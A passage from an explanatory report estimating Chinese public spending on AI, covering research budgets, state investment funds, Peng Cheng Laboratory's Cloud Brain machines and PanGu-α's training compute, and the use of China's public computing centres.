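Estimating defence spending on AI required more guesswork. The ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of science and technology spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that about 60% went to research (the share an earlier study had found for 2011), and that AI received 1–10% of the research money.

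| Type of research | Spending in 2018 (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The total is $2.0–8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China's government probably spent "a few billion dollars" on AI research in 2018, and at most closer to $10 billion. They asked readers to take only rough orders of magnitude from their work and not to cite rows separately. For example, even the lower defence figure could be too high, because they thought it highly unlikely that all the unexplained money was military.

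Colvin and colleagues applied a much stricter test and found only $138 million. They counted a project only if AI was its main subject, by the definition the US government uses for its own AI budget. A keyword search of the Key R&D Programs found 61 projects, of which 11 passed. Many of the others mentioned AI but had little or nothing to do with it.

The two results differ mainly because Acharya and Arnold extended their shares to the whole research budget, while Colvin and colleagues added up only the projects they could identify. The definition of AI also matters. Colvin and colleagues classed 0.7% of Key R&D spending as AI, against 3–13% in Acharya and Arnold's sample. If 0.7% held for all applied research and development, the table's figure for that category would fall from 11–37 billion yuan to under 3 billion. Colvin and colleagues advised against extending the shares in this way,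 because the foundation and the Key R&D Programs together cover only about a tenth of China's non-defence research spending and analysts had chosen them because they fund AI. Their $138 million is therefore a minimum. Acharya and Arnold's "few billion" remains the better guide to the national total, though there is a real possibility that it is too high.

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for a later year in comparable detail.

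### The $70 billion claim

Many American readers had seen a much larger number from VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, who told an audience in July 2018 that China's "total spending for artificial intelligence systems" had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say who was spending the money or that it was for research, and the method behind the figure is not public. The total could have included anything Chinese companies spent on products containing AI.

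Commentators treated the undefined $70 billion figure as government research spending. Acharya and Arnold describe an article in The Hill a year later that compared it with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, a comparison that makes sense only if the Chinese figure is also government research money. Others made similar comparisons using guidance funds. Colvin and colleagues cite a 2019 article that compared Tianjin's $15 billion with American federal research spending, although the Tianjin figure was not annual, not for research, not from the central government and not an actual payment.

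A figure of $70 billion for public AI research is implausible because it exceeds the $63.3 billion that China reported for public research in all fields combined in 2018. Adding all the supposed military research would bring the total to only about $90 billion, and AI would have to account for more than three-quarters of that. The projected growth from $12 billion to $70 billion in three years equals 80% a year.

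South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* pointed out that a lower estimate of Chinese spending would weaken some of the arguments for higher American spending. A month earlier, a US commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

### Military contracts

CSET's later study *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) relies on purchasing records rather than guesswork about defence research. It draws on more than 66,000 records that units of China's military, the People's Liberation Army, and state defence companies published in 2020. About 1.9% of the contracts they awarded between April and November concerned AI or autonomy, and the study examines 343 such contracts in detail. The buyers mostly wanted systems for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment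 would need repair, conducting information warfare, and helping unmanned vehicles navigate and recognise targets.

The researchers estimated from these contracts that the Chinese military spent $1.6–2.7 billion a year on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. This was about as much as the Pentagon spent, or more, depending on whether the American figure includes unmanned systems. The researchers treated $1.6 billion as a minimum because AI is still an emerging technology and more of its funding goes to research and development than to finished products. The estimate also depends on whether public contracts reflect the military's overall priorities, which nobody outside the military can check.

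These sums paid for equipment, whereas Acharya and Arnold's defence figure was for research, so neither estimate can be used to check the other. They are also a poor guide to training compute, since a drone that recognises targets can run a small model that someone trained cheaply elsewhere. More recent work has not produced a firmer number. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the military has integrated AI into its forces.

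### The national chip fund and the national AI fund

The largest state fund connected with AI is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which invests in the chip industry. It has had three phases. The first raised about $22 billion in 2014, the second raised about $29 billion in 2019, and the third, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Acharya and Arnold don't class the Big Fund as a guidance fund, because the central government uses it to invest directly. The first phase had no private capital, according to a Chinese commentary that Luong and colleagues quote. The finance ministry held 26%, the investment arm of a state development bank 23%, and the state tobacco company 14%.

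This money buys stakes in companies that make chips and chip-making equipment. At least 60% of the first phase's early investment went into chip manufacturing, and about three-quarters of the second phase's investment went into wafer-processing plants. The fund owns parts of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and of makers of memory chips. A stake in a factory adds nothing to a country's training compute until the factory produces AI chips and somebody buys them, which can take years. The investment is valuable because it gives China a domestic supply, which became more important after the United States imposed export controls. In the formula from the first section, the Big Fund could lower the price of a chip or raise its speed, but its capital is not part of the budget for buying chips.

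A separate national fund for AI followed in January 2025. Cao (2025), in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, describes it as a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund guided by the industry and finance ministries. Unusually for a Chinese state fund, it did not seek to raise several times its own capital from outside investors. Zhang (2025) reports that the third phase of the Big Fund is its only limited partner and supplied the full 60 billion. Adding that sum to the third phase's 344 billion would therefore count the same money twice.

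The AI fund can buy shares in AI companies. If the shares are new, the company receives cash that it can spend on chips, rented computing or engineers, whereas cash for existing shares goes to their previous owner. If the AI fund invested a fifth of its money each year, as the Big Fund did, it would invest about $1.6 billion annually. If the companies spent half of that on chips, they would spend $800 million a year, eight times the budget in the worked example.

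The National AI Fund's investments are mostly unknown. The investment database Fundable lists only one, in the robot maker Deep Robotics. Caixin's *Industry Ministry: 60 Billion Yuan National AI Fund Has Invested in a Batch of Projects* (2026) reports that Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's technology department, said in October 2026 that the fund had invested in a batch of good projects. The headline in Caixin's English edition describes the fund as backing model developers. But Wei named neither the companies nor the amounts, according to Sina's *Statistics on AI Investments by Three National Funds* (2026).

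The leading model developers now raise more money than a fund of this size could provide. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first funding round in June 2026. The Information lists its story about that round under the national AI fund but does not state there what stake the fund took. By late November, DeepSeek had raised nearly $16 billion more in another round, almost twice the AI fund's capital. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included powerful state-backed institutions and leading private technology investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names the state telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, as well as Tencent and others. The money the operators invested, like their spending on 5G, is not public money.

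In December 2025 the central government also launched a venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan at the national level. The fund is meant for early-stage investment in strategic and future industries generally, so only part of it can count as AI funding (Ouyang, 2025, *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*).

### Idle money, safe bets and crowding out

Critics of the funds have good evidence from China's own auditors. In 2018 the National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Luong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good projects and capable managers. One market research firm reported that many regions had set up AI funds even though they had few AI companies. Shanghai has plenty of companies, but the city's 1 billion yuan fund for modernising industry used on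 average only 20% of its money in 2018–2020. The fund later recovered, and by the end of 2024 the 16 smaller funds it supported had invested 16 billion yuan, about 71% of their planned size. The finance bureau rated its performance "good" but criticised its weak cash returns and vague goals.

Guidance funds also tend to avoid the young companies they exist to help. In 2018, about 6% of their investments were at the seed (earliest) stage and 19% were in start-ups, while nearly three-quarters were in companies that were already expanding or mature. Officials who lose public money risk their careers and gain little if a risky company succeeds. This caution is a serious failing for innovation policy, but it matters less for training compute, because large training runs need companies with enough money and staff to operate thousands of chips, and seed-stage start-ups seldom have either. Funds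 do more damage when they use their capital for other purposes. Auditors in Shandong, for example, found nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance-fund capital in loans and asset-management products.

The evidence that state money drives out private investors is weaker, although state-backed firms do dominate the market. According to TechNode (2020), they made up 26.6% of China's private equity and venture capital firms at the end of 2019 but managed 60.5% of the money. An analyst told Caixin Global (2020) that government-backed funds supplied about 75% of what leading private equity firms raised. In July 2026, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) described the state as the country's largest technology investor.

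A large state share, however, doesn't prove that state money crowded out private investors, who may have stayed away for other reasons. State-backed firms already managed around 59% of new money in 2014, before the boom in guidance funds. Luong and colleagues do cite a study from that year which found that guidance funds displaced private capital where venture capital was already well developed. That finding would apply more to Shanghai than to a poor inland province.

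Some funds have backed companies that went on to succeed. Luong and colleagues found a group of well-run funds with professional managers, and some of these reported high returns and real private participation. They judged the fund model very likely better than the subsidies and direct state ownership it replaced. Shanghai's recent funds invested in MiniMax, a model developer that listed in Hong Kong four years after its founding, and Biren, an AI chip designer that also listed there. The Big Fund has had success with SMIC, but it also backed Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that later went through bankruptcy reorganisation. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained or questioned several of the Big Fund's managers.

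Successful listings show that state investors can pick good companies, but they do not show that those companies needed the investment. MiniMax also had Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders and might have raised the same sum without Shanghai's money. The case for state capital is stronger in chip manufacturing, because factories cost billions of dollars and take years to earn a return, and the Big Fund's first phase had no private investors.

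## Peng Cheng Laboratory: a state-funded machine and the models trained on it

Public money led to training compute much more directly at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen than it did through the investment funds. By about mid-2021, the laboratory had Cloud Brain II, a machine with 4,096 AI chips. Researchers used half of those chips to train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with more parameters than GPT-3. Training PanGu-α probably took only about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-3, although the full machine could in principle have matched GPT-3's training compute in 12 days.

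### From 100 to 1,000 petaflop/s

Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) describes Peng Cheng Laboratory as government-backed. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020), the laboratory was in the first group of open AI platforms that China's science ministry approved.

The laboratory built Cloud Brain II with the Chinese technology company Huawei. The first phase opened on 29 November 2019 at 100 petaflop/s, and the partners planned to reach 1,000 petaflop/s the following year, according to the press release *Huawei and PCL Build Cloud Brain II* (Huawei, 2019). The machine consists of Atlas 900 clusters, which Huawei builds from its own Ascend 910 AI chips. In September 2020, Shenzhen Daily reported that tests would start in October and that the laboratory would install four such clusters to reach its target.

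The finished machine has 4,096 Ascend 910s, according to *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides by the laboratory's director, Gao Wen. The slides give each chip a 16-bit peak of 256 teraflop/s, about twice that of a V100. Together the chips peak at 1,049 petaflop/s, or 84% of the combined peak of the 10,000 V100s OpenAI used for GPT-3. The slides include results from June 2021, so the laboratory seems to have met its target either on time or some months late.

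Cloud Brain II's 1,000 petaflop/s is a figure for 16-bit arithmetic. Shenzhen Daily compared it with the international race to build the first "exascale" supercomputer, but that race was about 64-bit arithmetic, so the figure does not put the machine ahead of Japan's Fugaku as a general supercomputer.

It is unclear what Cloud Brain II cost and which government budgets paid for it. At $10,000 per chip, the V100 price used in the first section, the chips would have cost $41 million, and the whole machine roughly $90 million if chips made up the usual 44% or so of the total. The real price could be several times higher, since the Ascend 910 was faster than the V100 and Huawei supplied the chips, servers and software together.

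### How PanGu-α was trained

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes three models, with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters. The largest figure is usually rounded to 200 billion. The team collected nearly 80 terabytes of raw text, mostly web pages, and removed advertisements, duplicates and low-quality documents, which left 1.1 terabytes. The largest model's training set contained about 259 billion tokens.

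Storing that model takes about 750 gigabytes, while an AI chip of the time had 30–40 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than storage, because the computer also has to keep the planned change to every parameter. The team therefore divided the work among 2,048 chips in three ways:

- They cut the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four, and each group of chips passed its results on to the next, as on an assembly line.
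- Within each layer, they cut the main matrices into eight slices and gave each slice to a different chip.
- The resulting 128 chips held one complete copy of the model. Sixteen copies trained side by side on different text and then combined their adjustments.

This arrangement suits the wiring of a computing centre. Chips that share a layer exchange data constantly, so they sit in the same server, where connections are fastest. Complete copies of the model communicate least and can sit in different racks. To save memory, the team also discarded many intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which required extra computation.

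Midway through the PanGu-α training run, the team cut the number of chips from 2,048 to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments. The run therefore used at most half of the finished machine's chips, and a quarter for part of the time.

### What the tests showed

The published benchmark results are for the two smaller models. On 16 Chinese-language tasks, the 2.6-billion-parameter PanGu-α generally beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, especially when it had a few examples to learn from. The 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 2.6-billion-parameter one on all tasks that required writing an answer, but worse on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

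Zeng and colleagues report perplexities of 19.3, 17.7 and 15.6 for the three models, from smallest to largest. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The team also judged about 90% of the largest model's poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but its longer answers to questions still contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. These results show that the software could train a model of this size and that extra size helped, but they do not show whether PanGu-α could match GPT-3.

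### PanGu-α's training compute

The main uncertainty in PanGu-α's training compute is the number of tokens, for which two sources imply very different figures.

The lower figure comes from a rival team at the Chinese server maker Inspur. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, put PanGu-α's training compute at 796 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They counted 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of the usual 6, because recalculating the discarded results repeats the forward pass. Working backwards gives about 42 billion tokens. The usual rule then gives:

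6 × 207 billion × 42 billion ≈ 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The higher figure comes from the PanGu-α paper, which lists how many times the model was trained on each part of its dataset. Multiplying those numbers by the size of each part gives about 318 billion tokens, which corresponds to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. By that count, PanGu-α used a quarter more compute than GPT-3.

The lower figure is more likely. The paper's list is inconsistent with the percentages printed beside it, which give each source's share of the training text. The e-book entries imply a total of about 104 billion tokens, and the entries for public datasets imply 920 billion. Zeng and colleagues also call their models under-trained, because the loss was still falling when training ended. The largest model's final loss was 2.49, only slightly below the 2.58 of the model with a sixteenth of its parameters. None of this rules out the higher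 figure, and Wu and colleagues do not explain where they got their token count.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Training compute (FLOP) | In GPT-3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| PanGu-α, lower figure | 207 | 42 | 5.2 × 10^22 | 0.16 |
| PanGu-α, higher figure | 207 | 318 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.3 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 | 180 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.85 |

On the lower figure, PanGu-α was trained on 0.2 tokens per parameter. The numbers in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* work out to 1.7 for GPT-3 and about 19 for Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's laboratory DeepMind. A smaller model trained on more text would probably have made better use of the same chips.

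Yuan 1.0, which Inspur presented in October 2021, came much closer to GPT-3 in compute. Wu and colleagues list 4,095 petaflop/s-days for Yuan and 3,640 for GPT-3, but only Yuan's figure includes the recalculation. Counted the same way, Yuan used about 15% less compute than GPT-3. Yuan also scored far higher than "PanGu-α" on their question-answering tests, but the PanGu-α scores they cite match those of the 13-billion-parameter model.

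### Why no GPT-3-sized run followed at once

With all 4,096 chips running at 30% utilisation, Cloud Brain II would perform about 3.1 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run using as much compute as GPT-3's would take just under 12 days. If the lower token count is right, the laboratory did not train PanGu-α on that scale, even though it had the chips to do so.

A shortage of chips does not explain this. Inspur trained Yuan on 2,128 GPUs (graphics processors, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes), about as many chips as PanGu-α had at its peak, and reached 45% of their theoretical speed. A lack of text was not the main obstacle either, since PanGu-α's training set was nearly as large as the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

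Immature software is a better explanation. *CodeGeeX* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model for writing computer code, trained on 1,536 Ascend 910s with Huawei's MindSpore software. The developers report many unfamiliar engineering problems because both the chips and the software were new. Training on 850 billion tokens took two months, which implies that the chips ran at only about 3% of their peak speed. By optimising the software, the developers raised the number of tokens processed per day from 24 billion to 54 billion. If those rates are for all 1,536 chips, they correspond to 6% and 12% of peak speed.

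At 12% efficiency, a GPT-3-sized training run on all of Cloud Brain II would take four weeks instead of 12 days. At 3%, it would take about three and a half months, during which no one else could use the chips. CodeGeeX is only one model, and PanGu-α may have run more efficiently, but 30% looks optimistic for Ascend chips in their first years.

Cloud Brain II did well on standard speed tests. Gao reports that 1,024 of its Ascend chips trained an image classifier in 39 seconds, against 35 seconds for the same number of Nvidia A100s. On a small language model, 256 Ascends took 2.7 minutes, against 3.4 for the A100, though the A100 result came from an earlier round of the tests. Both models fit on a single chip, so the tests did not cover the hardest part of training PanGu-α, which was splitting one model into 128 pieces.

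Gao also presented the machine as a service that would give AI researchers computing power, data and models. PanGu was one of five model families, and the others were for vision, translation, graphs and combinations of text and images. The laboratory promised more than 80 petaflop/s, about 8% of the machine's total, to a software competition with over 5,000 contestants. It also ran three rounds of an event at which developers adapted more than 70 existing models to MindSpore. In April 2022 the laboratory and Huawei were still forming a joint group to work on technical problems related to Cloud Brain II, according to the MindSpore website.

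All this was a reasonable use of a public machine, particularly for a country that wanted an alternative to Nvidia, but it left less time for any single large run. The decision to halve the number of chips for PanGu-α came in the middle of training, so sharing the machine had at least some direct effect on the project.

### Wu Dao 2.0 and its 1.75 trillion parameters

Another state-backed institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, attracted more attention in June 2021 with Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but this is weak evidence of how much compute its training used.

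Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, made up of smaller networks called experts, so only its active parameters count toward its training compute. Wu and colleagues put the experts at up to 10 billion parameters each. If each token passed through one expert of that size, training would take 6 × 10 billion, or 6 × 10^10, FLOP per token. GPT-3 needed about 17 times as much per token, and a 1.75-trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters would need 175 times as much.

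The total also depends on how much text the model was trained on. The academy's text collection held about 2.6 terabytes, or perhaps 670 billion tokens if it had as many tokens per terabyte as PanGu-α's. Training on it once would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so Wu Dao 2.0 would have needed about eight passes through the collection to match GPT-3's compute. This rough estimate assumes one expert per token and leaves out any training on images.

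Sparse models can still perform well, and developers build them because they use little compute per token. In 2021, however, there was little evidence that Wu Dao's size had given it GPT-3's main strength, learning a new task from a few examples. Wu and colleagues knew of no mixture-of-experts model that anyone had used in that way. Even for ordinary models, estimating training compute requires the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), for instance, describes a model from the Chinese search company Baidu with over 260 billion parameters, but that figure alone is not enough to rank its training compute against GPT-3's.

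### Cloud Brain III

In November 2023, Gao announced a successor, Cloud Brain III, which would use a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, and reach up to 16,000 petaflop/s. Caixin reported that Gao said it would "probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform. If the 16,000 petaflop/s figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, Cloud Brain III could complete a GPT-3-sized training run in about 18 hours at 30% utilisation. In 90 days at that rate, it could do about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for roughly 120 such runs.

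It is unclear whether the machine is running or has trained any model. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *List of Major Projects for 2026* still has separate entries for a "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" research facility and its construction works. This is probably Cloud Brain III, though the list does not use that name or specify any chips. If so, the project was still under way more than two years after Gao announced it. Part of the machine could already be working, since the first 100 petaflop/s of Cloud Brain II was running a year before the rest was due.

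Leading AI supercomputers are improving 2.5-fold a year, so a sixteenfold increase is about three years of progress. Cloud Brain III would have kept pace with the leading machines if it had opened around the time of the announcement, but at the same rate, those machines would be another sixteen times faster by late 2026. The planned 16,000 petaflop/s is also less than 1% of the 2.185 million petaflop/s that China reported for its total intelligent computing capacity in June 2026.

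Cloud Brain II remains useful for smaller work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, estimates that training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of ten thousand advanced chips with at least 1,000 petaflop/s. Cloud Brain II reaches that speed but has fewer than half that many chips. For models with up to about ten billion parameters, the institute considers a few hundred petaflop/s enough. Shenzhen now has a separate cluster of about ten thousand Chinese-made AI chips, which the Global Times describes as the country's first of that size to use only domestic technology.

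## China's public computing centres, their chips and their use

Peng Cheng Laboratory built one machine, mainly for research, but most of China's public AI computing is in intelligent computing centres. These are data centres equipped mainly with AI chips, which cities and state telecom companies built to rent out. In 2025 many of these centres were mostly idle. By mid-2026, however, advanced computing was scarce and at least one large new cluster was almost fully booked. The idle centres did little to relieve the shortage, because many were too small, too remote or too hard to program for the customers who wanted more computing.

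### Who built the centres

Many of the centres are part of a national plan, "East Data, West Computing", to process data from the crowded eastern cities in western provinces, where power and land are cheaper. The NDRC and three other agencies proposed the plan in May 2021 and launched it in February 2022, when they approved eight hub regions and ten clusters of data centres, according to *Computing Power Storm* (2025) by the credit analysts Dagong. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that the NDRC estimated the overall cost at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion). Direct investment in the hubs had reached only 43.5 billion yuan when Che reported on it in *China invests US$6.1 billion in data centre infrastructure*.

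The state telecom operators built some of the largest sites. China Mobile's centre in Harbin, in the far north-east, has a peak of 6,930 petaflop/s. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) calls it the largest single cluster of any telecom operator in the world.

Cities and districts often built computing centres through companies they own, known as local government financing vehicles (LGFVs). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The ABCs of LGFVs* (2024) traces these companies to tax reforms in 1994, which left local governments with less revenue than they needed. They could not issue bonds or borrow from banks themselves, so they set up state-owned companies that could.

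Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, owns a company whose usual business is land preparation, property and urban renewal. In August 2024 it set up a computing subsidiary, which opened its first cluster seven months later. Dagong puts the cost of the first phase at 488 million yuan (about $68 million) for 2,000 petaflop/s, and the cost of the whole project at 2.2 billion yuan (about $310 million) for 10,000 petaflop/s. The subsidiary planned to build to order for large customers, sign long contracts with smaller ones and sell computing on demand.

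The whole project would cost about $31,000 per petaflop/s, which looks low. Dagong describes the first phase as a "thousand-card" cluster. If it has one or two thousand chips, each would have to be at least as fast as Nvidia's H100 to reach the claimed speed. The H100 peaks at about 1 petaflop/s with 16-bit numbers. The company may have counted the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise "with sparsity".

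Many other local centres are smaller. Jinan's city investment company built a 1,000-petaflop/s centre in 2023, and Wuhan's public centre, which opened in May 2021, has 400 petaflop/s. In Xiamen, a district science bureau and China Mobile's local branch developed a centre with over 2,200 petaflop/s, but Fujian Provincial Government (2026) notes that this figure includes resources the centre has integrated as well as its own.

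A Reuters review of government procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The state invested another 12.4 billion by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang in the far west. At Longgang's price, the total of 39.5 billion yuan would buy about 180,000 petaflop/s. That is less than a quarter of the 788,000 that CAICT reports for the whole country in June 2025, and the true share was probably smaller because Longgang's price looks low. Procurement documents may miss some state spending, but companies, including state-owned ones, seem to have paid for most of China's AI computing with their own money.

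### Why officials built ahead of demand

Local governments needed a new source of growth. For decades they had raised money by selling land-use rights and borrowing against land. Stanford APARC's *How China's Debt-Ridden Local Governments Are Rewriting Their Economic Development Playbook* describes how this income collapsed after 2020, when the central government restricted borrowing by property developers and covid-19 raised costs. By 2022 they had at least $8 trillion of hidden debt. Caixin's commentary *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) argues that local governments came to see AI infrastructure as a replacement for property, and paid for it with subsidies and special bonds. It calls the hoped-for cycle of investment, growth and tax revenue "a mirage".

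Building a centre adds to a city's investment figures even if no one rents it later. Visible projects also help officials' careers, according to TechSpot's summary of a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023) cites experts who estimated that each yuan spent on computing power could generate 3 to 4 yuan of GDP, but a centre without customers seems unlikely to produce that return.

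The central government also encouraged construction. The industry ministry (MIIT) and five other agencies set yearly computing goals for 2023–2025 in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that some developers had little interest in computing and built centres to get subsidised power or state-backed loans.

A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that investors and local governments counted on government bodies and state-owned firms as their main customers, and tended to build without considering real demand. However, figures cited by CAICT attribute only 9% of AI computing use to government and 53% to internet companies. Large internet companies run their own data centres, so a district computing centre with a few hundred petaflop/s had little to offer them.

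### How much of the capacity was in use

In November 2025 CAICT reported that use varied widely between intelligent computing centres, especially those led by local governments or state investment platforms. Though mildly worded, the finding is significant because CAICT is affiliated with the industry ministry, which promotes the centres.

Journalists had already reported much lower use. Four sources told Reuters in July 2025 that utilisation was around 20–30%, most likely meaning occupancy. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), another summary of the MIT Technology Review investigation, cites Chinese news outlets that put the unused share of new computing resources at up to 80%. The two estimates agree, but neither has a published method, and both may come from the same industry talk. Some of the unused capacity may also have been unfinished. EMARKETER counts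 over 500 centres launched in 2023 and 2024, of which just over 150 were operating.

Project cancellations support the reports of a glut. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

Some local centres were heavily used. CAICT reports use above 80% at a centre in Ningbo that opened in January 2023, and at one in the small city of Lichuan within three months of starting an AI service. In June 2025 a manager at a state-owned cloud company in Wuhan told the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025) that the company's centre was nearly 100% in use. High use is easier to reach when a centre is small or adds chips as customers arrive. The Wuhan company's centre has only 100 petaflop/s. Another in the city's Wuchang district was also planned to have 100 but had only 22 installed by December 2024, according to Hubei Daily.

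Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4% for all the country's computing facilities, far higher than the journalists' estimates. The official figure is a year newer and includes ordinary data centres, so it doesn't refute the reports of idle AI centres. Xinhua also doesn't explain what the ministry measured.

In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes between the share of chips installed in racks, the share allocated to customers and the share doing productive work. If the 71.4% is a rate of installation, much of the hardware could still be idle.

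### Why centres stood idle

Distance was part of the problem. The planners of East Data, West Computing wanted data to travel between the western centres and their users within 20 milliseconds by 2025. CAICT considers this basically achieved between the hubs. The project manager who spoke to Reuters said many facilities, especially remote ones, still missed the target. Both may be right, since a fast connection between two hubs doesn't guarantee a fast connection to each building or customer.

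Such delays are acceptable when training a model, because nobody is waiting for an answer, but often not when running one for users, which is called inference. Demand was moving from training to inference just as the western centres opened. Of 144 companies that registered large language models with the Chinese authorities in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training by the time Sixth Tone published its commentary. The others mostly adapted existing models, typically DeepSeek's, which were free to download and had cost relatively little to train.

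Rents fell accordingly. According to TechSpot, the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s dropped from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, and some owners preferred to leave their machines off rather than run them at a loss. (American rules had barred sales of the H100 to China since 2022, so these servers had probably come through the black market.)

The size of the centres mattered as well. A CAICT engineer quoted by Reuters put the number of licensed computing centres of all kinds at 7,000 or more. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, a public platform combines 20 centres totalling 3,555 petaflop/s, an average of about 180 each. According to CAICT, the platform had served 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan of computing. At Longgang's price, its centres would have cost about 780 million yuan. The centres also have customers outside the platform, so the 24 million yuan isn't their whole income,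 but pooling many small centres had clearly not produced a large market.

Linking centres into one big machine is possible in principle. China Unicom ran a training test across 300 km and kept over 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, and China Mobile reported 98% in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model. Such tests need expensive, carefully tuned connections, but most local centres have ordinary ones, and many use different chips from one another.

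A program written for Nvidia's chips won't run well on Huawei's Ascend chips until engineers adapt it, as the developers of CodeGeeX found. Some centres bought both kinds, along with chips from smaller Chinese makers. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (October 2024) reported mismatched chips as a cause of idle capacity. Officials want a national cloud service to hide these differences, so that customers can order an amount of computing without choosing a chip. They aim to connect public centres nationwide by 2028, but this looks much more feasible for inference, which splits into many small jobs, than for training, where chips must constantly exchange results.

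Meanwhile, the NDRC tried to prevent more unwanted centres. In 2025 it reviewed the whole sector, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A source told Reuters that new projects would need a signed purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use.

### Full clusters in 2026

Despite these controls, China's installed intelligent computing capacity grew from 788,000 petaflop/s in June 2025 to 2.185 million a year later, by official figures. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers, according to CAICT. The second almost certainly is too, because the increase between them is exactly the 177% that officials report.

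Much of the growth came in about half a year. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1.59 million petaflop/s for the end of 2025, twice the June figure. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) gives 1.882 million for March 2026. Part of the jump may come from better counting, because local statistics do not always agree. CAICT credits Beijing with more than 33,000 petaflop/s at the end of 2024. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives a total of 60,000 a year later, with 38,000 added during 2025, which implies only 22,000 at the end of 2024.

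Demand caught up with the most advanced part of this capacity. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, July 2026) reported shortages of advanced computing as more people used language models and AI agents, while some lower- and mid-tier capacity stayed underused. Liang blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. A manager at Tencent's financial cloud business said in November that computing rentals had grown 62% in the first quarter and that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global. Cloud companies benefit from claims of scarcity, but Zheng, who also sells computing services, said surplus and shortage existed "at the same time".

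Shenzhen's new cluster, which has roughly 14,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, is the clearest example of a full one. Its second phase opened on 26 March 2026. DIGITIMES's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* reports that customers had taken all of the first phase and that nearly 50 companies, universities and institutes had signed up for the second. It gives an "overall utilization rate" of 92%. This must be the share of capacity that customers had booked, because no training run gets near 92% of its chips' peak speed, and CAICT considers even 40–50% good.

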